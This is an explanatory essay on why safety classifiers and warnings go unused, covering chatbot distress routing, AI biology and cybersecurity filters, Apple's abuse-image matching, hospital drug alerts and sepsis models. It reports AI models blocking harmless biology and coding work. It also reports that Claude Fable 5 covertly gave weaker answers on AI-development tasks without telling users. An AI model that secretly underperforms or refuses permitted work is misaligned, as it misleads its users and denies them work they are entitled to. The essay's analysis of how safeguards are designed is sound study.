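OpenAI's September plan to send users in acute distress to a reasoning model relied on this router, which would override the user's choice of model. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate into breaking them. By September 28 the feature was in testing. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch was temporary and applied to single messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that some paying subscribers were furious that they could not turn the feature off.

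The slower models received sensitive messages only briefly. On October 3, OpenAI updated Instant and announced that it now handled distress as well as Thinking did. From then on, the router would send these messages to Instant unless the user had chosen a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the change was meant to give people a helpful response more quickly.

On December 11, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and Go, its cheapest subscription, to the reasoning model. They would get GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* explain the change as a way "to maximize choice". Automatic switching stayed on for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more.

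There are two accounts of why OpenAI rolled back the router. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because people did not want to wait. The router was also expensive because it increased free users' use of reasoning models, from under 1% to 7% according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* treats the change as a way to save money.

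OpenAI says that free and Go users preferred the ordinary chat, and that the distress feature was no longer needed because GPT-5.2 Instant did better on safety tests. Outsiders can partly check this using scores OpenAI published on the day of the change. The scores in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) measure how often each model avoided a response that breaks OpenAI's rules, with 1 as a perfect score.

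| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 0.684 | 0.995 | 0.915 |
| Self-harm | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.963 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.785 | 0.938 | 0.955 |

The new fast model, Instant, did far better than the previous generation's reasoning model on two tests and about the same on self-harm. It did better on delusions than Thinking, the reasoning model released alongside it, but failed 6.2% of the self-harm cases, compared with 3.7% for Thinking. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so failure rates in ordinary use should be much lower. The company also used its own models to grade the answers, and the tests measured whether models avoided forbidden responses, which is a lower standard than helping someone in a crisis.

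The evidence for the October claim is weaker. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update raised Instant's score on delusions, psychosis and mania from 0.273 to 0.926. But it gives no score for Thinking, so readers can't tell whether the two models were equal.

The claim about daily users is even weaker, since it comes from one unnamed person and includes no number. It is still plausible, because OpenAI has openly acted elsewhere on its observation that users prefer faster responses. In January 2026 it reduced the time its reasoning model spends on a standard question for that reason, and it made another small cut in February.

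Both accounts could be true, because the router did two jobs. It sent hard questions of every kind to the slower reasoning model, and for a short time it sent distressed users there too. Nearly all the delay and expense must have come from the first job, because the messages that OpenAI associates with psychosis or mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance together make up only about 0.1% of the total. If a reply from the slower model costs ten times as much as one from the fast model, sending those messages to the slower model adds about 0.9% to the bill. If the detector flagged ten times as many messages as it should have, the increase would be about 9%, but OpenAI has not published how many it flagged.

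Cost and delay explain well why OpenAI ended automatic switching for everyday questions, but not why it kept no separate route for people in distress. Such a route would have affected few users and cost little if the detector was reasonably precise. The improvement in Instant is a better explanation for the lack of a separate route, and the timing supports it. The Decoder and Gizmodo both date distressed users' loss of the slower model to December, but according to OpenAI's own notes, most of them had lost it in October. Nobody outside the company knows whether OpenAI would have kept the slower route if Instant had scored badly.

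OpenAI said it might bring the router back for free users once the technology improved. In August 2026 it gave them a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Think button for harder questions, according to *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that one model now gives Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and long replies, reducing the need to switch. Free users still have to ask for a slower answer. Someone in a crisis is unlikely to think of doing that, so their safety depends mostly on how well the default model responds.

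### Cheap tools that still go unused

If cost were the main obstacle, tools should go into use soon after they become cheap to run. Google's probes fit that pattern. The classifiers that could have flagged Allan Brooks's conversations fit it less well, because OpenAI had already paid to run some of them on more than 3 million conversations for research.

Research needs only a sample of messages. A company could estimate that 0.01% of messages show signs of psychosis or mania by scoring 10 million and finding about 1,000 that do. To protect every user, it would have to score every message, every day. A large study therefore shows that the tool works on live data and that the company can afford the study, but not that it can afford full coverage.

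Two-stage screening weakens the cost explanation because a company can cover every conversation without having an expensive model read them all. OpenAI's first set of emotional-use classifiers already had a similar two-step design. A company could also begin with overnight reviews of its heaviest users' conversations. By 2026, a large developer that runs its own models would need to show actual figures to support a claim that it left a distress classifier off because of cost alone.

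In the worked example, if a probe-based system adds 1% to compute and no noticeable delay, the compute cost falls from $2,000 to $100 per million messages and the $1,000 cost of delay disappears. False alarms still cost $2,000, about 95% of the new total.

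## The view that false alarms make tools unusable

Engineers who build classifiers often see false alarms as the main obstacle to using them. Probes that are cheap to run have strengthened their case, since wrong flags can now account for most of a tool's cost. They argue that a classifier can do well on every laboratory test and still be useless in production. If the harm is rare enough, nearly all the flags will be wrong, and the company will spend its time blocking or investigating innocent people.

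### How rare harms produce so many false alarms

Three numbers determine a classifier's precision:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

Base rate times recall is the share of all conversations that the classifier flags correctly. The last product in the formula is the share it flags wrongly.

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 of them harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall. The classifier then catches 950 of the day's 1,000 harmful conversations. The false-positive rate determines how many harmless conversations it also flags.

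| Per day | False-positive rate of 0.05% | False-positive rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 950 | 950 |
| False flags | About 5,000 | About 300,000 |
| Precision | 16% | 0.3% |
| False flags for each correct one | About 5 | About 316 |
| Reviewers needed, at 80 flags each | About 75 | About 3,760 |

The lower rate is realistic for a good classifier with a narrow task. Anthropic's January 2026 system for weapons questions refused 0.05% of live queries, counting both correct and mistaken refusals.

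If the company blocks every flagged conversation, a user who has five harmless conversations a day will be blocked by mistake about once every 13 months at the lower rate, and about once a week at the higher one. These are averages, and a nurse who asks about overdoses or an engineer who tests software for weaknesses will be blocked far more often than someone who asks for recipes.

If the company sends the flags to staff instead, each reviewer sees about 13 real cases a day at the lower rate. At the higher rate, a reviewer sees one every four days and may start to assume that every flag is wrong.

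Catching all 1,000 harmful conversations would raise the classifier's precision only from 16% to 17%, but halving its false alarms would raise it to about 28%. For half of its flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the base rate of harmful conversations.

A second check can achieve this if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose another classifier, with 95% recall and a 3% false-positive rate, runs only on the 5,950 conversations that the better classifier flagged. If the two classifiers' errors are unrelated, about 900 correct flags and 150 false ones remain, and precision rises to 86%. But real classifiers often make the same mistakes. For example, both could easily flag a crime novelist's harmless question about poisons.

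Blocking can be worthwhile even when precision is low. At the higher rate, it is worthwhile if stopping one harmful conversation matters more than wrongly interrupting 316 harmless ones. Most people would accept that many interruptions to stop a biological weapon but not a rude joke.

### Fable 5's biology safeguards

Anthropic accepted false alarms on a large scale in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Fable 5's classifiers diverted most biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the safeguards cautiously and expected them to catch harmless requests.

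Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the reasons in more detail. The company's tests showed that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a weapon. Dangerous requests are also hard to tell from useful ones. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the germ it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A broad classifier let people in other fields use Fable 5 at once and let Anthropic start selling it sooner.

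How often users encountered these safeguards depended heavily on what they asked. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions included a diversion. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports results from two companies that test AI models. Artificial Analysis saw diversions on about 8% of a mixed set of tasks, while Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

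In a small test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous author put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight academic subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
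| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier clearly reacted more to a question's subject than to its danger, though with only 15 questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance. In this test, the user got an error message and no answer from the weaker model, and the author warns that one such error can halt a longer automated job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports similar complaints from users whose sessions stopped mid-task.

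The giraffe question was a false alarm because it was harmless, but the classifier was working roughly as Anthropic intended, since the company had chosen to block almost all biology. Reducing these false alarms therefore required changing the policy as well as improving the classifier.

Anthropic made both changes on August 7. It rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's own testing, biology diversions fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so professional biologists can't yet rely on Fable 5 for research or drug development. Anthropic's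 Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no figure for recall before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether the update reduced protection. Still, the company removed most of the diversions within two months of launch, which suggests that more of them came from haste and deliberate caution than from a fixed limit on how well a classifier can sort biology questions.

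In late June, Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity safeguards by adding a classifier to block a newly reported way around them, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately blocks some requests it considers probably harmless, as a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier then reaches only material in this margin, not the dangerous material. Some of the false alarms are therefore part of the defense, and a more accurate classifier would not remove them unless Anthropic also narrowed the margin.

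### Complaints from programmers

Complaints about false alarms in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had been rising sharply since October 2025. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April, people objected when its filters blocked their ordinary work. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports that month on GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults. The reports involved prompts in Russian, cybersecurity teaching material, and computational biology. Some users said the filters blocked their security work even though Anthropic had already approved exemptions for it.

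False alarms can send paying customers to a competitor. In a forum thread titled *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, a reply on behalf of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several developers, said that the new filters were noticeably stricter and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. The reply suggested switching to another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

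The number of complaints is a poor measure of the error rate. Thirty reports would mean 300 wrongly blocked users if one in ten of them files a report, but 30,000 if one in a thousand does. Calculating the rate also requires the total number of requests, which is missing, and complaints can rise because more people are using the product. The reports do show what kinds of work the filters interrupted.

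OpenAI had a similar dispute in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, a category that requires extra safeguards. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive proof the model belonged in that category but could not rule it out. On the day of release, OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its classifiers might affect legitimate developers "while we calibrate".

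When the classifiers flagged a request, the system sent it to the less capable GPT-5.2 (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, 2026). Some users had to work this out for themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a subscriber who noticed that the tool had slowed down posted a log from February 12 showing that GPT-5.2 had answered. In a notice quoted in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it planned to tell users about the switch and direct them to its trusted-access program.

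That program lets security professionals verify their identity and get fewer restrictions. OpenAI has since divided it into two levels, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorized attacks on a client's systems. Anthropic's program for biologists works on the same principle. Both exempt the people whose honest work looks most like an attack, which should remove many false alarms without making the classifier more lenient toward unverified users. They do less for students and hobbyists, who may have no employer to vouch for them. The subscriber who posted the log also wrote later that the switching had come back despite verification.

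A false alarm can do more harm to developers who build products on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that developers can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a certain level. If a developer has not given each user a separate identifier, the developer's whole organization can lose access, so false alarms about one customer could cut off all the others.

OpenAI later softened its first response to a flag. According to OpenAI, a flagged request to some GPT-5.6 models goes through a slower extra check, then continues if the answer is safe. The user can choose a faster, less capable model instead of waiting. Most false alarms now only delay the answer. However, an account with many recent flags may get the extra check on every request, including requests unrelated to security or biology.

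### Apple's plan to detect abuse images

Fewer false alarms would have solved most of the problems in these disputes. But Apple's plan to find images of child sexual abuse shows that a tool can have a very low error rate and still never be deployed.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would check photos as they uploaded them to iCloud, the company's online storage. The phone would reduce each photo to a short code, called a perceptual hash, which stays the same if someone crops or resizes the picture. It would then compare this code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images. The system was designed to find copies of those images, not to judge what a new photo showed.

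The phone could not read the result of the comparison, which it attached to the photo in encrypted form. Apple's servers could decrypt the results only after an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches. A second, independent hash would then check the matching images, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. An Apple employee would look at low-resolution copies before the company closed the account and reported it to a child-protection organization.

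Apple (2021) reported in its security review that its matching system produced three false matches in tests on 100 million ordinary photos. To be safe, the company assumed a much worse rate of one in a million. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false match. The chance of 30 false matches there is far below one in a trillion, provided that the errors are independent. Apple set the number of matches needed to flag an account high enough to keep the risk of wrongly flagging any given account under one in a trillion, even for a library larger than any that existed. Across a billion accounts, the expected number wrongly flagged would be under 0.001.

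The threshold also lowered recall, because the system would never have reported someone with 20 known abuse images. It would have missed new images too, since they were not on the list.

The main objection was that the system could be used to search for other material. A government might order Apple to add political images to the list, and the system would find those just as accurately. To guard against this, Apple promised to use only codes that child-protection groups in at least two countries had supplied independently, and it relied on its reviewers to catch anything else. Critics could reply that a government might also pressure the company or change the law. A lower error rate would not answer this objection, because the concern is that the system would work as designed but for a different purpose.

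Apple postponed the plan within weeks and abandoned it in December 2022. Victims of abuse later sued the company for failing to detect images of them in iCloud.

Apple had announced another tool at the same time, a classifier in its Messages app that warns children before they view or send a sexually explicit image. New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple’s Concerning Privacy Changes* objected that such classifiers often have significant false-positive rates. Apple released the warnings in December 2021, after dropping a plan to notify the parents of younger children. A mistaken warning delays a child for a moment, and the image never leaves the phone. Because the consequences of a flag were so different, Apple released the more error-prone tool and withdrew the one that would almost never make a mistake.

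In a similar case, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a hidden safeguard. When the model detected work on building advanced AI systems, it gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected to the secrecy, and within about a day of the launch Anthropic apologized and agreed to make the safeguard visible. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic explained that users can't probe a hidden safeguard for weaknesses, so the company can target it more narrowly and cause very few false alarms. By making the safeguard visible, Anthropic accepted that there would probably be more of them.

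### When false alarms justify leaving a tool off

Companies tolerate many more false alarms when they fear a catastrophe. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic diverted nearly all biology questions on Fable 5 but does not divert them on Claude Opus 5 because it considers that model less dangerous in biology. The same kind of classifier was available for both models. So "too many false alarms" means too many for the harm the company expects to prevent, and outsiders can seldom check that estimate.

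For less extreme harms, low precision is a good reason not to block conversations automatically. It is a weaker reason not to run the classifier at all, because a company can respond to a flag in ways that do much less damage when the flag is wrong.

The mildest response to a flag is to record it, which does not interrupt the user. However, a label such as "possible psychosis" is sensitive and could leak or end up in court. As in a silent trial, the company can use the records to learn how often the classifier fires and where it goes wrong. Anthropic keeps traffic from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

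Staff can also review a random sample of flags. Only 0.3% of the flags from the classifier with the 3% false-positive rate are correct, but reviewers who checked 1,000 of them a day would find about three harmful conversations daily. If they checked 1,000 random conversations a day from all traffic instead, they would find one every ten days. Even this poor classifier therefore makes reviewers about 32 times as productive, and 13 of them could handle the sample. They would still miss nearly all of the 950 harmful conversations the classifier correctly flags each day, so sampling is more useful for discovering problems and improving the tool than for protecting each user.

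The chatbot can show a gentle prompt, such as a message with a helpline number, to everyone the classifier flags. About 300,000 harmless conversations a day would get one. Some users would find it irritating or stop confiding in the chatbot, but each mistake would do little harm compared with a refusal or a call to the police.

For harms that develop over weeks, a chatbot company could borrow Apple's idea of waiting for several matches. Suppose a user has 20 harmless conversations in a month. With a 3% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false flag is about 46%, but the chance of five or more is only about 1 in 4,000 if the errors are independent. Someone in serious distress for most of the month would easily pass five. The errors would not be fully independent, because a novelist writing about suicide might set off the classifier every day, but a reviewer could usually recognize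 the novel after a few messages. Waiting for five flags would be useless against weapons requests, where a single answer may be all the user needs.

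## The view that people stop heeding warnings: evidence from hospitals

Flags only help if staff act on them. Human-factors researchers argue that alert fatigue makes people miss the few warnings that matter. Hospitals are a good place to test this because prescribing software records both the warning and what the doctor did next.

### How often doctors override drug warnings

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software checks the order against a database of safe doses and dangerous combinations, and against the patient's recorded allergies and other drugs. If it finds a problem, it shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or dismiss the warning and proceed, which is called an override. Some systems require a password or a reason to override the most serious warnings, while others require only a click.

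Heleen van der Sijs managed the introduction of such a system at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam. In the thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009), van der Sijs recalls doctors complaining about useless warnings and admitting they often confirmed orders without reading the warnings.

*Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers on doctors overriding drug warnings, nine of which gave numbers. Doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings in most categories. The main exception was serious overdoses, where they overrode about a quarter. At a teaching hospital in Amsterdam, 36% of the year's 150,358 orders raised a warning. Doctors overrode 90% of these roughly 54,000 warnings, and the other 5,400 or so led them to cancel or change the order.

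Override rates have stayed high since then. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about drug combinations.

An override is not necessarily a mistake. The doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs for years, or may plan to monitor the patient's blood. The database may treat a skin cream like a pill, and an old stomach upset recorded as an allergy can set off a warning. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, therefore argues that hospitals should not treat overrides as a direct measure of fatigue or unsafe care.

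The override rate can be misleading, as one alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease shows. According to *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode it 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those overrides, the reason they selected was that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart, or talk to the patient. Selecting a reason doesn't prove that they followed through, but these are sensible next steps.

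Warnings can also do good even if doctors override most of them. In Amsterdam, doctors heeded only 10% of warnings, but those still changed thousands of orders a year. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, though studies with disappointing results may be less likely to be published.

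### Bedside alarms in intensive care

A bedside monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm through electrodes on the chest. It also tracks blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It sounds an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, or when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. The most urgent alarms keep sounding until somebody silences them.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm recorded over 31 days in five intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes. A nurse looking after two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

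Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythms against the monitors' other recordings. For example, they looked for a drop in blood pressure when the heart had supposedly stopped. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false.

| Alarm | Number checked | False |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
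| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast, dangerous rhythm) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause of three seconds | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (usually harmless) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

The overall figure depends heavily on one patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the electrodes and who accounted for 45% of the alarms checked. False alarms can also have trivial causes, such as toothbrushing, which can produce a signal that looks like ventricular tachycardia.

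Even true alarms often needed no treatment. Of the 502 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, 334 came from one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of the other 168 were for episodes lasting at least 30 seconds, the point at which treatment guidelines apply. Those 12 made up about one in 300 of all ventricular tachycardia alarms, true and false, excluding that patient's. But they came from six patients, five of whom died.

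The study measured alarms, not how nurses responded to them. Its best evidence that staff miss real alarms comes from another hospital, where a patient's death became public in 2010. Several alarms for a low heart rate had sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

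Alarms also take up time when nurses do respond. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a 2020 review, puts the time at 35% of an intensive care nurse's working hours.

### Overload, distrust or good judgment?

There are three competing accounts of why staff ignore warnings. The first is that staff have limited attention, and each extra warning uses some of it, even if it is correct. The second is that staff learn that a particular alarm is usually wrong and stop taking it seriously. The third is that most warnings don't apply to the patient being treated, so staff are right to dismiss them and "fatigue" is the wrong word for it.

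A hospital could tell these apart by changing the number of warnings and their accuracy separately.

| Change | If overload is the cause | If distrust is the cause | If staff are judging correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove half of all warnings at random | Staff respond better to the rest | Little change | Little change |
| Keep the number the same, but replace many false warnings with valid ones | Little change | Staff gradually respond better to every warning | Staff heed more warnings in total, but respond to each valid one as before |

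Most of the evidence comes from weaker comparisons. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who got fewer than 10. This supports the view that too many alerts overload people, but the nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or busier wards, and part of the study relied on the nurses' own reports.

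A survey of 70 intensive care nurses in Germany is evidence against this view. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between nurses who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. The nurses most bothered by alarms may also have cut their hours, which would hide an effect of working more days. A more basic problem, noted in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, is that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue.

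If people learn to distrust warnings, they should override them more often over time. This happened in one study reviewed by van der Sijs and colleagues, where the override rate for warnings about definite allergies rose from 49% to 73% in five years. But the hospital may also have added less useful warnings during that time, which would have raised the rate too.

The override rate did not rise for a more specific warning about giving common painkillers, such as ibuprofen, to patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Doctors overrode it 40% of the time in both 2020 and 2024, and slightly less often in between, according to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*. The warning appeared only 2,361 times over those years, so most doctors had little chance to get tired of it.

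The same data strongly support the idea that doctors are using their judgment, because overrides varied between patients in ways that exhausted people clicking at random would not produce. Doctors overrode 60% of these warnings if the patient had taken such painkillers before, but only 4% if not. They also overrode fewer warnings for patients who break the drugs down very slowly, who face a greater risk.

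*Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found a similar pattern among outpatients. The odds that a clinician would accept a warning about a drug combination were 0.03 times as high if the patient had already received the drug. If clinicians accepted 20% of warnings about new drugs, they would accept fewer than 1% of warnings about drugs the patient had already taken. Earlier use is a reasonable sign that a patient tolerates a drug, but not a guarantee, because the patient's dose, health or other drugs may have changed.

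Doctors also pay some attention to how serious a warning is. In one hospital study that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed, doctors overrode 27% of serious overdose warnings and 53% of minor ones. The gap was much smaller for warnings about drug combinations, where they overrode 85% of serious warnings and 93% of minor ones. In another study, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of the doctors' decisions to override a valid warning.

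Harm was also fairly rare. Three studies found that patients had a bad reaction after 2% to 6% of overrides. Two of them also assessed whether the harm was preventable. One found preventable harm after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none. But if the 0.8% rate applied to the roughly 49,000 overrides at the Amsterdam hospital, it would mean about 390 cases of preventable harm a year.

Good judgment can't explain every override, though. In a survey of British general practitioners, 22% admitted dismissing warnings about drug combinations without checking them. In another study, doctors overrode 48% of valid warnings about wrong doses for patients with kidney problems.

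*Reasons provided by prescribers when overriding drug–drug interaction alerts* (2011), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes a study of prescribers who overrode these alerts. More than 70% of the overrides involved critical drug combinations, and 53% of the prescribers gave no clinical justification. Some may have had a good reason but not typed it in.

The three accounts can all be partly true. Doctors seem to dismiss many warnings for good reasons, but once they are used to dismissing them quickly, they also dismiss some without reading them. A hospital that only counts overrides can't tell which warnings were dismissed for good reasons and which were dismissed unread.

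### A warning that doctors could hardly dismiss

If doctors override too many warnings, a hospital can make overriding harder. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this with warnings against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Strom considered this one of the very few drug combinations proven to be clinically important, so it was a good candidate for a strong measure.

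The team changed the ordering system at two hospitals to block doctors from prescribing one drug to a patient who was taking the other. Doctors could override the block only by certifying that the patient needed both, a step the team deliberately made inconvenient. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop".

The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners to the block or to the usual procedure, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. Over about six months, 342 orders triggered one or the other. Success was defined as the prescriber not reordering the drug within ten minutes, which happened in 57.2% of cases with the block and 13.5% with the usual procedure.

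The university's ethics board then stopped the trial early. Four patients in the group with the block had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of the four came to harm as a result. The same board had initially rejected the trial because it thought the block would so obviously work that giving some patients only the usual procedure was unethical.

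The block triggered on 194 orders, and prescribers dropped about 85 more of them than they would have at the usual rate. If the combination causes a serious bleed in one patient in 50, the block would have prevented one or two bleeds while delaying treatment for four people. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous the bleeds and delays are, which a count of reorders within ten minutes doesn't measure.

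The trial also provides evidence about why doctors override warnings. Prescribers went ahead 86.5% of the time with the usual procedure and 42.8% of the time with the block. About half of the usual overrides disappeared once overriding took effort, which suggests that many were not firm medical decisions. But the four delays show that some prescribers may have given up on a drug their patient needed.

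The hospitals dropped the block. When Penn Medicine described the trial, an order for both drugs prompted a call from a pharmacist, and about 300 patients a year still received both, which is sometimes the right treatment, for example for people with HIV. Unlike the blocking software, a pharmacist can ask why the patient needs both drugs.

### Two tools for predicting sepsis

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment can save lives, but doctors often find sepsis hard to recognize as it develops. Many hospitals therefore use software that estimates each patient's risk and alerts staff when the risk is high.

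Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, makes a widely used model that predicts sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

| | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| Total | 38,455 |
| Patient had sepsis | 2,552 |
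| Model raised an alert | 6,971 |
| Model raised an alert and patient had sepsis | 843 |
| Model missed the sepsis | 1,709 |

Epic's sepsis model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis, and 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It also identified the patients an alert could have helped most, 183 people with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, but staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one such patient. The model scored 0.63 on a standard scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

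Much of that gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well by that measure if it detects that doctors are already worried. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's definition is less meaningful to patients, though its analysis was not wrong. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

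Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and did better than the old version at every site. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

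Staff would still have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours, because the model keeps rescoring the same patients. Ignoring repeat alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

As of August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one. The new version had been available for three years and had performed better at all four sites.

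Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another tool, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, or TREWS. A 2022 study followed its use in five hospitals. The main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. Patients were less likely to die in the hospital if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 3.3 percentage points, or 18.7% in relative terms, which implies a death rate of roughly 14% instead of 18%.

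This does not prove that the system saved lives, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. An overstretched team, the example given in Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, might respond to alerts late and also give worse care in other ways, so its patients would die more often even if the alerts had no effect. Clinicians may also confirm an alert sooner when the signs of sepsis are clear, and those patients may be easier to treat. The researchers adjusted for how sick patients were, but they could not measure everything a clinician notices.

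The comparison also leaves out patients in hospitals without the system. It suggests that a quick response to an alert is associated with a better outcome, but it doesn't show how the same hospitals would have done without alerts.

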